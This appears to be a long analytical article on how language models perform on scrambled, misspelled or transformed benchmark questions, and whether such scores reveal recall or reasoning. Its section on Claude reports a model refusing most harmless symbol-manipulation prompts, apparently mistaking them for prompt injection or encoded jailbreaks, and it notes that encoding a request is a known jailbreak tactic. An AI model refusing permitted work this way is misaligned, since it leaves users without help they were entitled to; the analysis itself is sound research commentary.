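| Wording | "Not not" before numbers and adjectives, or words replaced by their opposites or by labels that the prompt defines |
| Mixing | Two problems that alternate by line, by word or by character, of which the model must solve only the first |
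| Reversal | The sentences, the words, or the letters within each word in reverse order |
| Grids | Text that runs in a zigzag, around the edge of a rectangle, or back and forth along rows or columns |

Only some of these scramble the text in the ordinary sense. The changes of wording leave nearly everything readable, and mixing adds a second problem that the model has to ignore. An average over all 13 therefore covers very different tasks. Golikov and colleagues give these average drops in accuracy:

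| Model | Available as | Average drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | Commercial service | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Commercial service | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Commercial service | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Open weights | 47% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | Open weights | 55% |

The test had only 60 problems, so the 3-point difference between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may well be noise. Both models lead the open models by far too much for noise to explain.

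The 7% drop in 2026 can't be compared directly with GPT-4's drop in 2023, which was about 4% on both the news questions and AQuA-RAT, because the newer test is harder in several ways. A single misread symbol can ruin an AIME problem, there are no options to choose from, and several of the transformations break up the text more thoroughly than a letter scramble does. For instance, mixing two problems by character turns "baker" and "kiwis" into "bkaikweirs". To measure how much models have improved, old and new models would have to be tested on the same items.

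All the models did fairly well when the wording was changed. The open models did much worse on reversals and grids. Two of them, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, scored 0% both on problems mixed by character and on the rail fence cipher. Both methods separate letters that are normally next to each other in a word.

How the text is laid out can matter as much as whether its letters are out of order. Two of the grids use the same characters and differ only in the direction of reading. The horizontal snake runs left to right along the first row, right to left along the second, and so on. The vertical snake goes down the first column and up the next. Here is "A baker fills 6 trays" in both, with dots for spaces:

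```
Horizontal snake     Vertical snake
A.baker              Aerlsra
.sllif.              .k.l.ty
6.trays              bafi6.s
```

| Model | Horizontal snake | Vertical snake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 65% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 16% | about 1% |

In the horizontal version, rows alternate between normal and reversed text. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost no trouble with it. In the vertical version, neighbouring letters of a word are on different rows, so the model has to keep count of its position to collect them. A person with a pencil could copy out either grid without much thought. Golikov and colleagues attribute the gap between the two versions to models' training on text that runs from left to right.

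They also conclude that the open models' reasoning is "overfit to standard textual formatting". The scores don't establish this, because a model that scores 0% on the rail fence cipher may be able to solve the original problem but unable to read the zigzag text.

The commercial and open models also differ in more than openness. The open models have between 7 and 120 billion parameters and date from 2025, while the commercial ones are from early 2026. The results show that the stronger models did better, but not that openness made a difference. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models than the commercial ones tested, so the drops may overstate how much these transformations would lower current models' scores.

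Some of the weaker models wrote a great deal before failing. On the rectangle, Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens per response and got nothing right. Many of those responses probably reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens. Qwen3 averaged 13,000 tokens on the vertical snake, so the limit can't explain most of its failures there. Golikov and colleagues describe such responses as unproductive loops, in which a model neither restores the text nor gives up.

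### Refusals by Claude

Claude Opus 4.6's average drop was close to that of the open models, but for a different reason. In tests by Golikov and colleagues, it refused the vast majority of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. They suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged these prompts as attempts to make it follow hidden instructions (prompt injection) or break its rules (jailbreaking).

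This is plausible, since people who want a forbidden answer do sometimes encode the request and ask the model to decode it first. The prompts in this test had the same form, telling the model to follow a "protocol", reverse the transformation on the input and then carry out the task it found. Nobody outside the company can tell from the responses alone which part of the system caused the refusals. Trying several wordings, such as asking for the restored text in one request and the solution in another, would show whether the form of the prompt was responsible.

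The token limit, rather than refusal, may explain a few of the missing answers. Claude Opus 4.6 ran at its highest reasoning setting under the same limit as the other models, and a model that reasons at great length can reach the limit before it answers. Whether Claude refused or ran out of tokens, the 41.7% drop reflects how often it answered such prompts, not how well it can read scrambled text or solve the problems. The drop therefore doesn't show that Claude is worse than GPT-5.4 at either.

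The refusals still matter to anyone who wants to use the model on garbled input, such as text from a faulty scanner, because a refusal helps them no more than a wrong answer would.

### Several problems in one prompt

Restoring a problem adds text to the prompt and response before the model starts to solve it. Golikov and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether earlier work in the same response makes later reasoning worse. They put several unaltered, unrelated AIME problems in one prompt, told the model to solve them all, and scored only the last. They raised the token limit to 128,000 and gave credit if any of the model's final answers matched the correct answer to the last problem, in case the model had answered out of order.

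All the open models that Golikov and colleagues tested, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem. The commercial models lost less accuracy, but because of the cost, they were tested only with one problem and with four. The researchers also measured attention in some of the open models, the weighting that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. They argue from these measurements that the solutions to earlier problems draw attention away from the current one.

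This could account for part of the drop on transformed problems, but the experiment doesn't show how much. Restoring one AIME problem correctly takes a few lines, while solving three others first can take many thousands of tokens. The effect is probably small for a model that restores the text on the first attempt. It could be much larger for a model like Nemotron-7B, which used most of its token allowance on the rectangle without reaching an answer.

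## Why accuracy falls: broken tokens and damaged numbers

Altering a question can lower a model's score by making the words hard to recognise or by changing the problem itself. Scrambling the letters but leaving the numerals intact mostly makes words harder to recognise. If a typo changes a numeral, the correct answer can change too.

### One word in three forms

The word "rolls" in the baker problem can reach a model in at least three forms:

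| Input | Possible tokens | What has changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| rolls | rolls | Nothing |
| rolls, one letter at a time | r, o, l, l, s | The tokens |
| lorsl | l, ors, l | The tokens and the order of the letters |

A model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, that training has adjusted to reflect how the token is used. The embedding of "rolls" already carries information about bread. The pieces of "lorsl" occur in thousands of unrelated words, so the model has to infer in its later layers that together they stand for "rolls".

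The middle row separates the effect of unfamiliar tokens from the effect of jumbled letters. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, normally cuts a word the same way every time. Researchers can bypass it and feed the model a correctly spelled word in smaller pieces. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this on 20 benchmarks in *Broken Tokens?*, using either random splits or one token per character.

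| Model | Performance kept, random splits | Performance kept, single characters | GSM8K, normal tokens | GSM8K, single characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 87.3% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 82.0% | 66.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 73.9% | 38.1% |

Only Qwen kept more than 90% of its performance, but even OLMo did much better than one might expect of a model never trained on text cut up this way.

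All three models had been trained to follow instructions. Models without that training gave garbled replies, such as "I aam glade tio hear", to single-character input. Zheng and colleagues found that models treat the unusual tokens as misspellings. A model that only continues text imitates the apparent mistakes, while one trained to answer requests replies in normal English.

Changing how a number is split into tokens can even improve accuracy. Llama's tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left. When the researchers grouped the digits from the right instead, as people do with commas, Llama's accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

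How well a model tolerates unusual token splits also depends on the language. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages and found that Llama-3.1-8B lost 41% of its accuracy on average when text was split into single-character tokens, about twice its loss on the 20 benchmarks above. The tasks differed, so language may not explain the whole gap. But languages that the tokenizer already splits into more pieces were more sensitive to further splitting.

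According to *TokSuite* (2025), tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos, because one wrong letter breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Two models that are equally good at arithmetic could therefore score differently on a scrambled benchmark if their tokenizers differ.

### How models rebuild a word from its letters

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked inside three models for words rebuilt from single characters. They split multiple-choice questions into characters and compared the model's internal state at each character with the embeddings of every token in its vocabulary. They counted a token from the normal version of the question as recovered if it was among the five closest matches anywhere in the text. At each model's best layer, Gemma-2-9B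 recovered about 96% of these tokens, Llama-3.2-3B between 56% and 71%, and Qwen2.5-7B between 51% and 55%.

To test whether the models use the words they rebuild, the researchers removed the part of the internal state that pointed towards the rebuilt word. They did this at the positions of the word's letters, from a chosen layer onwards. Accuracy fell sharply when the removal started in the early layers and hardly changed when it started late. The models therefore seem to rebuild words early and use them soon afterwards.

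Stopping the letters of each word from attending to one another in the first five layers reduced the number of recovered words. Accuracy fell much more when the blocking started in an early layer than when it started in a late one. This suggests that the early layers combine neighbouring letters into a word.

The recovery score doesn't explain why some models lose less accuracy than others. On a set of easy school science questions, Qwen recovered 54% of the tokens and lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama recovered 70% and lost 35.8 points. Qwen may represent some words in a form that this method doesn't detect. The pattern is clearer within model families, where Yang and colleagues found that larger models recovered more words in the early layers and lost less accuracy.

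### When the letters are also out of order

All of these experiments kept the letters in order. A scrambled word is harder to rebuild because the model has to work out the letters' order as well as which pieces belong together.

*Word Form Matters* tested this with real scrambles in Llama models of 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers chose words of at least ten letters that normally form a single token, and rearranged some or all of the letters between the first and last. "Relationship", for example, became "relatinioshp". They measured how closely the model's internal state at the last token of the scrambled word matched its state for the original word, where 1 is a perfect match.

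The two states were unrelated at the start and grew more alike in later layers. The final similarity score was close to 1 when the researchers scrambled a quarter of the inner letters, but only about 0.5 when they scrambled all of them. In the 70-billion-parameter model, however, the score for heavily scrambled words fell in the later layers, perhaps because the model began to process them as different words.

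Replacing the rest of the sentence with underscores made almost no difference, even for the most heavily scrambled words. The researchers concluded that these models rely on a word's form and, unlike human readers, don't use context when the form is unclear.

That conclusion may not apply to short words. Readers can usually identify a ten-letter word from its letters alone if the first and last are in place, but they need context to know whether "ormf" is "form" or "from". These models also process text from left to right, so their internal state at a scrambled word cannot reflect what comes after it. The measurement would therefore miss a model that worked out the word later, while reading the rest of the question or writing its answer.

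Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, compared splitting the same text into different tokens with adding typing errors. They gave OLMo-2-7B many altered copies of 164 short programming tasks, and the new splits made it fail more often than the changed letters did. Unfamiliar tokens can therefore lower accuracy even when the text is intact. The comparison isn't quite even, because the typing errors affected only the written description of each task and left the prompts shorter than the new splits did.

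### Small errors on four benchmarks

In the most detailed study of why accuracy falls, *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues damaged the text much less than a full scramble does. They altered 5% to 30% of the words in each question, using either keyboard errors, which replace one character with its neighbour on the keyboard ("expkains"), or swaps of two adjacent characters ("porblem"). For comparison, they added filler such as "um" and "you know" without changing any existing words.

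They tested four open models on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. Besides BoolQ and GSM8K, they used PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. These are the scores of Qwen3.5-9B at a 10% rate:

| Benchmark | Clean | Keyboard errors | Swaps | Filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | 87.8% | 80.3% | 81.2% | 87.0% |
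| PIQA | 89.2% | 72.5% | 72.1% | 88.4% |
| HellaSwag | 86.3% | 69.3% | 70.8% | 87.3% |
| GSM8K | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |

Filler barely lowered accuracy, while swaps in one word out of ten lowered Qwen's GSM8K score by 27.6 points. The other models lost between 20 and 28 points on the same test. With swaps in 30% of words, Qwen scored only 16.3%.

Larger models lost less accuracy, but the problem remained. Llama-3.3-70B lost 13 points on GSM8K from swaps at the 10% rate. On Chinese arithmetic problems, it lost 30 points from the equivalent of a keyboard error. But that test replaced a whole Chinese character with one that has a nearby code in the character set, which can remove far more meaning than one wrong letter in an English word.

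### Is it the length or the broken words?

Misspellings also lengthen the prompt. To test whether the extra length lowered accuracy, Zhu and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on 500 GSM8K questions with typing errors, filler or neutral padding that matched the length of the misspelled versions. In the table, fragmentation is the number of new tokens divided by the number of tokens in the clean prompt.

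| Version | Average tokens | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 59 | 0 | 69.4% |
| Filler | 63 | 0.010 | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 0.010 | 66.2% |
| Keyboard errors | 62 | 0.080 | 64.2% |
| Swaps | 62 | 0.079 | 68.2% |

The padding result shows that a few extra tokens need not lower accuracy much. The evidence that broken words lower it is weaker. Accuracy was 2 points lower with keyboard errors than with padding, a difference of 10 questions that could be chance. Swaps broke up the text just as much, but accuracy with them was 2 points higher than with padding.

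The swap result is also hard to reconcile with the main experiment. The model lost 1.2 points in this smaller test but almost 28 in the main experiment, on the same benchmark and at the same rate. The swaps in the smaller test may have fallen on fewer numerals, but that is a guess.

A larger analysis covered 4,160 questions that models had answered correctly in their clean form. Models were more likely to answer wrongly when the text was more fragmented, even after the researchers controlled for length. But the analysis pooled four rates of damage, and a higher rate breaks more words and also alters more numerals, so these results can't fully separate the effect of broken words from that of altered numerals.

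A test on Llama-3.3-70B also suggests that fragmentation isn't the whole explanation. Errors like those of a text scanner fragmented GSM8K questions more than swaps did, yet the model scored 91% with scanner errors and 79% with swaps, compared with 95% on clean text. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanner errors produce more familiar fragments. They may also leave numbers easier to recover. A reader can tell that "5O" with a capital O means 50, but can't tell from "21" alone that it was originally "12".

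### Attention and the words it lands on

Zhu and colleagues propose that broken words also lower accuracy by drawing the model's attention away from the rest of the question. In one GSM8K problem, typing errors increased the prompt from 48 tokens to 63, and the fragments received 67% of the attention measured in the middle layers. The model answered 4 instead of 14.

However, the amount of diverted attention didn't predict how much accuracy fell. Llama-3.1-8B diverted less attention on GSM8K than on BoolQ but lost much more accuracy. Forcing the model to attend less to unusual tokens lowered accuracy further, by up to 31 points on GSM8K, presumably because it needed the fragments to work out the words.

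To separate the two effects, the researchers ran each model on a clean question and recorded its attention pattern and token embeddings. They then ran it on the version with swaps, substituting the clean attention, the clean embeddings or both. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each substitution restored on 100 GSM8K questions. A negative number means the substitution lowered accuracy further.

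| Restored | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Embeddings | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

Restoring attention alone clearly lowered accuracy in every model except Mistral, where the result could be due to chance. Restoring both recovered about half or more of the lost accuracy in three models. Qwen's percentages are unreliable because swaps had lowered its accuracy by only 14 points in this sample, so each question changes the share recovered by about 7 percentage points.

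The researchers conclude that attention is useful only if the tokens being attended to are intact. This makes sense for a changed number. If "12" has become "21", more attention only gives the wrong number more weight. Restoring the embeddings also restores the original numbers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of readable words from the effect of correct quantities.

### A changed numeral poses a different problem

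Swapping letters in "trays" makes the word harder to read, but swapping digits in the baker problem changes the correct answer. Turning 12 into 21 changes it from 22 to 76, and turning 50 into 05 instead changes it to 67.

If the answer key still lists 22, a model that solves the altered problem correctly will get no credit. To get credit, it would have to guess that the number was a mistake or remember the original problem.

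Damaged numbers seem to account for much of the fall in accuracy in Zhu and colleagues' mathematics results. They analysed 237 cases in which a model had solved the clean GSM8K problem and then received a version with swaps. When a swap hit a numeral, the answer became wrong in 77% of cases, compared with 33% otherwise. Once they accounted for whether a numeral was hit, neither the share of corrupted tokens nor the amount of diverted attention helped predict which answers would change.

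The researchers do not report re-marking the altered problems, so some of the 77% may be correct solutions to new problems. They could easily check this by calculating the new answer to each problem and counting how often the model gave it.

The swaps hit words at random, so the 77% and 33% come from different sets of problems. Problems with more numerals were more likely to be hit and may also have been harder. In a more controlled test, the researchers used GSM8K problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Accuracy fell by 21 points when the swaps were in the relevant text and by 2.5 points when they were in the irrelevant sentence. This confirms that location matters, but swaps in the relevant text could still have changed the correct answer.

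GPT-4o's results on GSM8K also suggest that damaged numbers lower accuracy. The model lost 9 points when Yu and colleagues reordered all the letters in the longer words but left the digits alone, and 18 points when Zhu and colleagues made swaps in just 10% of the words. The prompts differed, and the second test had only 100 questions, but if readability were the only problem, the lighter scrambling would probably have done less harm.

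Damaged numbers can't be the whole explanation, since answers became wrong in 33% of cases without a damaged numeral. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) protected both digits and number words to keep altered values from skewing their results, but scores on mathematics problems still fell. The Qwen models' average accuracy across several languages fell from around 40% on clean text to 27% with a 70% rate of typing errors.

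Researchers can also test how a number's written form affects a model without changing the number's value. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) does this with 336 pairs of GSM8K problems, using changes such as "$5" to "5 dollars", so the original answer key remains valid.

### Putting the original words back

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the tokens of each corrupted word with the original ones, all four models returned to their clean accuracy on GSM8K. The researchers note that this was bound to happen, because the replacement recreates the clean question. It does show that the damage was in the input, since the models performed as before once they had the original text. They would recover in the same way whether they had first solved the problems by reasoning or by item recall.

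Repairing the text without access to the original was much harder. A spelling checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to keyboard errors on BoolQ, but lowered scores further when the errors were swaps, because it sometimes chose the wrong dictionary word. Warning Llama-3.1-8B that the text might contain errors lowered its scores in all four conditions tested. Asking the model to correct the text first recovered half the accuracy lost to keyboard errors on GSM8K, but on BoolQ its accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because it rewrote parts of the passage it needed to answer the question.

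The researchers also built a repair program that looked for rare words, unlikely tokens and unusual splits. It was fairly good at finding corrupted words and restored about two thirds of them correctly, but the repairs did not reliably improve accuracy on either benchmark. A wrong correction can do more harm than a visible misspelling, and a dictionary can't be used to detect that "21" should be "12".

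Writing out the steps helped GPT-4o solve problems, but swaps still lowered its accuracy. On 100 clean GSM8K questions, it scored 42% without a chain of thought and 90% with one. With swaps, it scored 40% and 70%, respectively.

### Two very different results for GPT-5.4

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. The table shows how many points the model lost at a 10% error rate on 100 questions from each benchmark, with gains shown as negative numbers.

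| Benchmark | Keyboard, reasoning off | Keyboard, high reasoning | Swaps, reasoning off | Swaps, high reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | 11 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| PIQA | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| HellaSwag | 6 | 23 | −3 | 8 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 9 | 15 | 23 |
| Average | 9.3 | 14.7 | 5.0 | 8.7 |

They conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage. This may be true, but the difference between 9.3 and 14.7 points comes from about 22 answers out of 400. If the scores came from separate sets of questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1.5 to 12.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. A paired comparison might show whether it is.

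The loss of 14.7 points looks strange beside the much harder-looking tests of Golikov and colleagues, in which GPT-5.4 lost about 3% on average. (Another version of their results puts the loss at 7%, the figure given earlier.) The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Zhu and colleagues | Golikov and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | Four benchmarks, mostly with answer options | AIME problems without options |
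| Alteration | One error in each of 10% of the words | 13 transformations, most affecting the whole text |
| Original recoverable? | Often for words, rarely for numerals | Always |
| Rule in the prompt? | No | Yes, for all but the simplest |
| Told to restore the text first? | No | Yes, for most |
| Reasoning setting | High | Extra high |

The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.4 is good at following a stated rule that restores the text exactly, however odd the text looks. Random typing errors come with no such rule, and some destroy information. This fits the 23-point loss from swaps on GSM8K, where swaps can alter numerals and make the answer key wrong.

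Damaged numbers explain the 14.7-point average drop less well. That average is for keyboard errors, and most of the drop comes from BoolQ and HellaSwag, which seldom depend on exact numbers. A strong model should be able to read "expkains". When Cao and colleagues scrambled every word of the supporting text in 2023, GPT-4 lost only about 4 points on news questions. GPT-5.4 may have done so much better on AIME because of the instructions to restore the text, the higher reasoning setting or the different tasks, but nobody has tested these separately.

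The scoring method could also affect measured accuracy. In an experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, typing errors seemed to raise Claude Haiku's accuracy by 22% while lowering Claude Opus's by 9%. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code, and the scoring program checked only the last. With more typing errors in the prompt, Haiku more often wrote a single block, so the program checked the right one. When the testers scored every block, the improvement disappeared. A similar change in how GPT-5.4 presents its answers could exaggerate its drop in accuracy, although there is no direct evidence of this.

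A fair comparison would give GPT-5.4 several versions of the same GSM8K problems, with the same reasoning setting and answer format. Two versions would reverse the letters of every word, one with the rule explained and one without. Two more would add typing errors, one leaving the numerals intact and the other changing them and recalculating the answers. Comparing the first two would show how much explaining the rule helps, and comparing the other two would show how much of the loss in accuracy comes from numbers that no longer match the answer key.

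## Whether a score shows recall or reasoning

People infer recall from opposite results on scrambled benchmarks. If a model's score falls, they conclude that it depended on familiar wording, and if its score stays high on badly damaged text, they conclude that it already knew the questions. If a model scores 90% on the originals and 50% on the scrambled versions, someone who suspects recall can cite either the 40 points it lost or the 50 points it kept, so no result would count as evidence of reasoning.

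How to interpret a score depends on whether the scrambled question still determines its answer. If it does, a falling score could indicate recall, because memorized text tends to be tied to its exact wording. Nwadike and colleagues include this in their definition of memorization, which they describe as retrieval that typically succeeds "only under small surface-form perturbations". If the question no longer determines its answer, a high score could indicate recall, because no model can work out an answer from missing information.

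| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recoverable scramble | The model read enough of the question, then solved it or recalled the answer | The model may have failed to read the question, to solve it or to recognise it |
| Unrecoverable scramble | The model probably recalled something, unless it guessed or used other clues | Very little follows, because nobody could have derived the answer |

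Whether a scrambled text is recoverable has to be judged from the information left in it, not from how readable it looks. According to *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (2026), many models keep "notable performance" when nearly every word has its letters shuffled and people can hardly read the text. They also cope with text that contains several times more invisible characters than visible ones. Both changes can leave enough information to work out the answer, so success on such text isn't in itself a sign of recall. The shuffled kiwi problem looks much more readable, but it has two possible answers.

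### Could the model read the question?

A model that answers the original correctly and a recoverable scramble wrongly may simply have failed to read it, since scrambling breaks up familiar tokens. Before blaming the loss of familiar wording, researchers need to know how many questions the model could unscramble. A simple formula then predicts its score:

> Scrambled accuracy = p × original accuracy + (1 − p) × guessing rate
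>
> p = share of the questions that the model unscrambles

A model that answers 90% of the original questions correctly and can unscramble 60% of them should score 0.6 × 90% = 54% if it can't guess the rest. If each question has four options and the model guesses blindly, it should gain another 0.4 × 25% = 10 points, for a total of 64%. If the actual score matches the prediction, trouble reading the scrambled text is enough to explain the whole drop from 90%.

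Yu and colleagues published the figures needed to try this on GSM8K. They had models answer the scrambled problems and, in a separate task, restore the text. They generally describe accuracy as an exact match but never define it for the restoration task, and one of the GPT-4o restorations they print changes some of the words. Their unscrambling score may therefore differ from p, the share of questions restored in full. GSM8K has no answer options, so the guessing rate is close to zero.

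| Model and scramble | Unscrambling score | Original accuracy | Predicted | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B, inner letters reordered | 53.2% | 59.3% | 31.5% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o, letters of each word reversed | 95.3% | 91.8% | 87.5% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, all letters reordered | 39.5% | 97.0% | 38.3% | 51.3% |

The prediction for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, is less than 2 points off. We would expect this if Gemma was about as accurate on the scrambled questions it could read as on the originals, and failed the rest. But the match could also be luck, because the other two results show that the formula can miss widely in either direction.

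GPT-4o could restore nearly all the reversed text when asked, but it scored 19 points lower than predicted when solving the problems. The prompts may explain part of this gap, since only the prompt for restoring the text mentions the scrambling. GPT-4o may also have unscrambled the text less accurately while working on the solution. If it was as accurate on the questions it unscrambled as on the originals, it must have unscrambled only about 74% of them while solving (68.3 ÷ 91.8), instead of 95%.

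Llama-3.1-70B did better than predicted. If the unscrambling score counts only full restorations, Llama restored about 39 or 40 of every 100 questions but solved 51, so it must have solved at least 11 or 12 that it had not fully restored. Even if the questions it restored were also the easier ones, that would explain very little of the gap between its predicted and actual scores, because solving all of them would raise the prediction only from 38.3% to 39.5%.

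The most likely reason is that a model doesn't need the whole text, since an error in a name, for example, rarely changes the answer. But a model that had memorized the problem could also recognize it from a few words and recall the answer. Llama's extra 13 points are compatible with both explanations.

A more careful study would record whether the model restored the text of each question and whether it solved the problem. Researchers could then compare accuracy on restored and unrestored questions instead of assuming that the model fails everything it can't restore. Having the model restore the text and solve the problem in the same response would also help, because p would then describe what the model read while solving.

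### Why a good fit doesn't rule out recall

Even if the formula predicted every score exactly, it would not separate recall from reasoning, because accuracy on the original questions already includes both. Suppose two models each score 90% on the originals and unscramble 60% of the questions. One works out all its answers, while the other recalls the answers to 80% of the questions and works out half of the rest. The formula predicts the same score for both.

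| Model | Original | Scrambled, if recall still works after unscrambling | Scrambled, if scrambling blocks recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works out its answers | 90% | 54% | 54% |
| Mostly recalls them | 90% | 54% | 30% |

If the memorizing model rebuilds the original wording, in writing or internally, it can still recall the answer, and the two models get the same score. Its score falls further, to 30%, only if scrambling blocks recall. It then has to solve every question it can read, and it succeeds on half of them.

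People hope to detect that larger fall, but a model that works out all its answers would also score 30% if it could unscramble only a third of the questions. To conclude that a fall shows recall, researchers therefore need to measure how much of the scrambled text the model could read. They also need some reason to think that the model wouldn't recall an answer after unscrambling the question.

GPT-4o may be missing 19 points because scrambling blocked recall, and the published scores don't rule this out. Giving GPT-4o its own restored text in a new request wouldn't settle the question either, because it could use the same method, whether recall or reasoning, as it did the first time.

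### Correct answers to recoverable questions

A score that stays high has the same problem. It shows that the model can get what it needs from scrambled text, but not whether it then recalls the answer or reasons its way to it. A paraphrase is a harder test of recall in this respect, because a model can recover the exact words it may have memorized by unscrambling a question, but has no fixed procedure for recovering them from a paraphrase.

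Memory may also help a model unscramble the text. The models in *The Riddle Riddle* could complete some riddles from the first 40% of the words. A model that knows a text this well could use the words it can read to fill in those it can't. Contaminated questions might then lose less accuracy than new ones when scrambled, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a falling score were a sign of recall.

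A score that stays steady when the text is scrambled rules out the simplest kind of recall, in which a model produces an answer only when it receives the exact tokens it saw in training. This applies only if the model answers immediately, because a model that first writes out the unscrambled question supplies those tokens itself.

Scores on scrambled text are more informative when the model can't have seen the questions in training. GPT-4 did far better on the 2023 news questions with scrambled text than with random letters, and the difference must have come mainly from reading the text. But most of these questions required little more than finding a fact in a sentence, so the scores are better evidence that GPT-4 can unscramble text than that it can reason.

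### Correct answers when the information is gone

Success on an unrecoverable scramble is much stronger evidence of recall. Suppose a test has 40 shuffled problems like the one about the kiwis, each with two answers that fit the words equally well. A solver with no memory of the problems should get about 20 right, and would get 30 or more right by chance only about once in 900 tries.

The score also gives a rough estimate of how many items the model recalls. If it always answers recalled items correctly and guesses the others, then:

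> Share recalled = (score − guessing rate) ÷ (1 − guessing rate)

For a score of 75% and a guessing rate of 50%, the share recalled is 0.25 ÷ 0.5, or half the items.

The estimate is accurate only if the guessing rate is. Writers of word problems have habits, such as putting the smaller number first, and a model that has learned them could choose the published arrangement more than half the time without having seen the problem. Answer options and their format can also help a model guess, as they did on NonsenseQA. The best way to find the guessing rate is to write new problems in the same style, shuffle them in the same way and see how often the model gets them right.

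The type of answer also matters. A model that recognises "capital" and "Australia" in a shuffled and damaged question can answer "Canberra" through fact recall, even if it has never seen the question. Arbitrary details, such as how many kiwis Oliver picked on Friday, are much better for detecting item recall, or memory of the question itself, because general knowledge doesn't supply them.

The LeetCode test by Sendyka and colleagues comes close to meeting these conditions. It includes newly published tasks, and the models solved none of them when the text was heavily damaged. This provides a guessing rate, which a test of old tasks alone would lack. Some doubt remains because many of the old tasks are standard exercises. A model might recognize the type of exercise from a few surviving words and could then write the usual solution without having memorized that task.

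### Puzzles with a missing clue

Deleting a necessary piece of a question has the same effect as scrambling it beyond recovery, and makes it easier to say exactly what is missing. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) did this with 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each puzzle gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations. The solver has to infer the rules and translate new phrases.

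The researchers removed from each puzzle the example whose loss would affect the most questions. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains the word *hoti* ("is"). Without it, two of the questions use a word that the puzzle no longer explains. By this criterion, removing a single example could make a question unanswerable in 46 of the 53 puzzles. The researchers also made a second version of each puzzle by removing an example at random.

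The prompt told the models to rely only on the examples and to answer "N/A" if the information was insufficient, but they seldom gave that answer. Across the 106 shortened puzzles, GPT-5.4 never abstained because of a deletion, and Gemini 3 Flash did so twice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 21 times, but almost as often after a random deletion as after a damaging one.

Majmudar and Filatova then prompted Gemini to compare each shortened puzzle with the original and its answer key, and to assess whether the answers could still be derived. For 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on a version it had labeled unsolvable as on the original, with the same score on 14 and a higher score on seven. Its score on a Cherokee puzzle, for example, rose from 70% to 90%.

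This is weaker evidence of recall than it looks, because the scores cover whole puzzles and a deletion usually affects only some of the questions. If Gemini got the damaged questions wrong both before and after the deletion, its score would stay the same without any recall. Majmudar and Filatova take the 14 ties to mean that Gemini gave identical outputs, but equal scores don't establish that. The seven improvements could be partly due to chance, since each model answered each version only once. The most relevant figure is accuracy on only the questions that lost a necessary word.

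Gemini could still answer one of those questions correctly if it had memorized the published solution or learned some Pali from other texts. In some languages, it could also infer a missing word from parts that occur in other examples. The test for damage treats each word as a unit, so it misses these clues. Gemini classified 13 of the 46 supposedly damaged puzzles as still solvable.

Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge that they don't separate memorization from knowledge of the language or from inference. Their results make it doubtful that Gemini always derived its answers from the examples, but they don't show that it recalled solutions to these particular puzzles. Newly written puzzles in an invented language would rule out both recall of a published solution and earlier knowledge of the language.

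We can learn very little from a wrong answer to an unrecoverable question. Even a model that reasons well cannot work out the answer, and abstaining would be the best response. The error also doesn't rule out contamination, because the model may have memorized the item but failed to recognise it in its damaged form.

### Models trained on the test

All these arguments would be easier to settle if researchers controlled the models' training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained dozens of small models from scratch and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, which has 5,000 problems with written solutions, into their training text. Models trained on up to ten copies scored about as badly as those that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, scores jumped nearly to the maximum.

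The researchers then made two new versions of the problems, changing only the wording in one and only the numbers in the other. The gains vanished on both. Every score listed for these versions is 0.04% or lower, however many copies of the test the model had seen.

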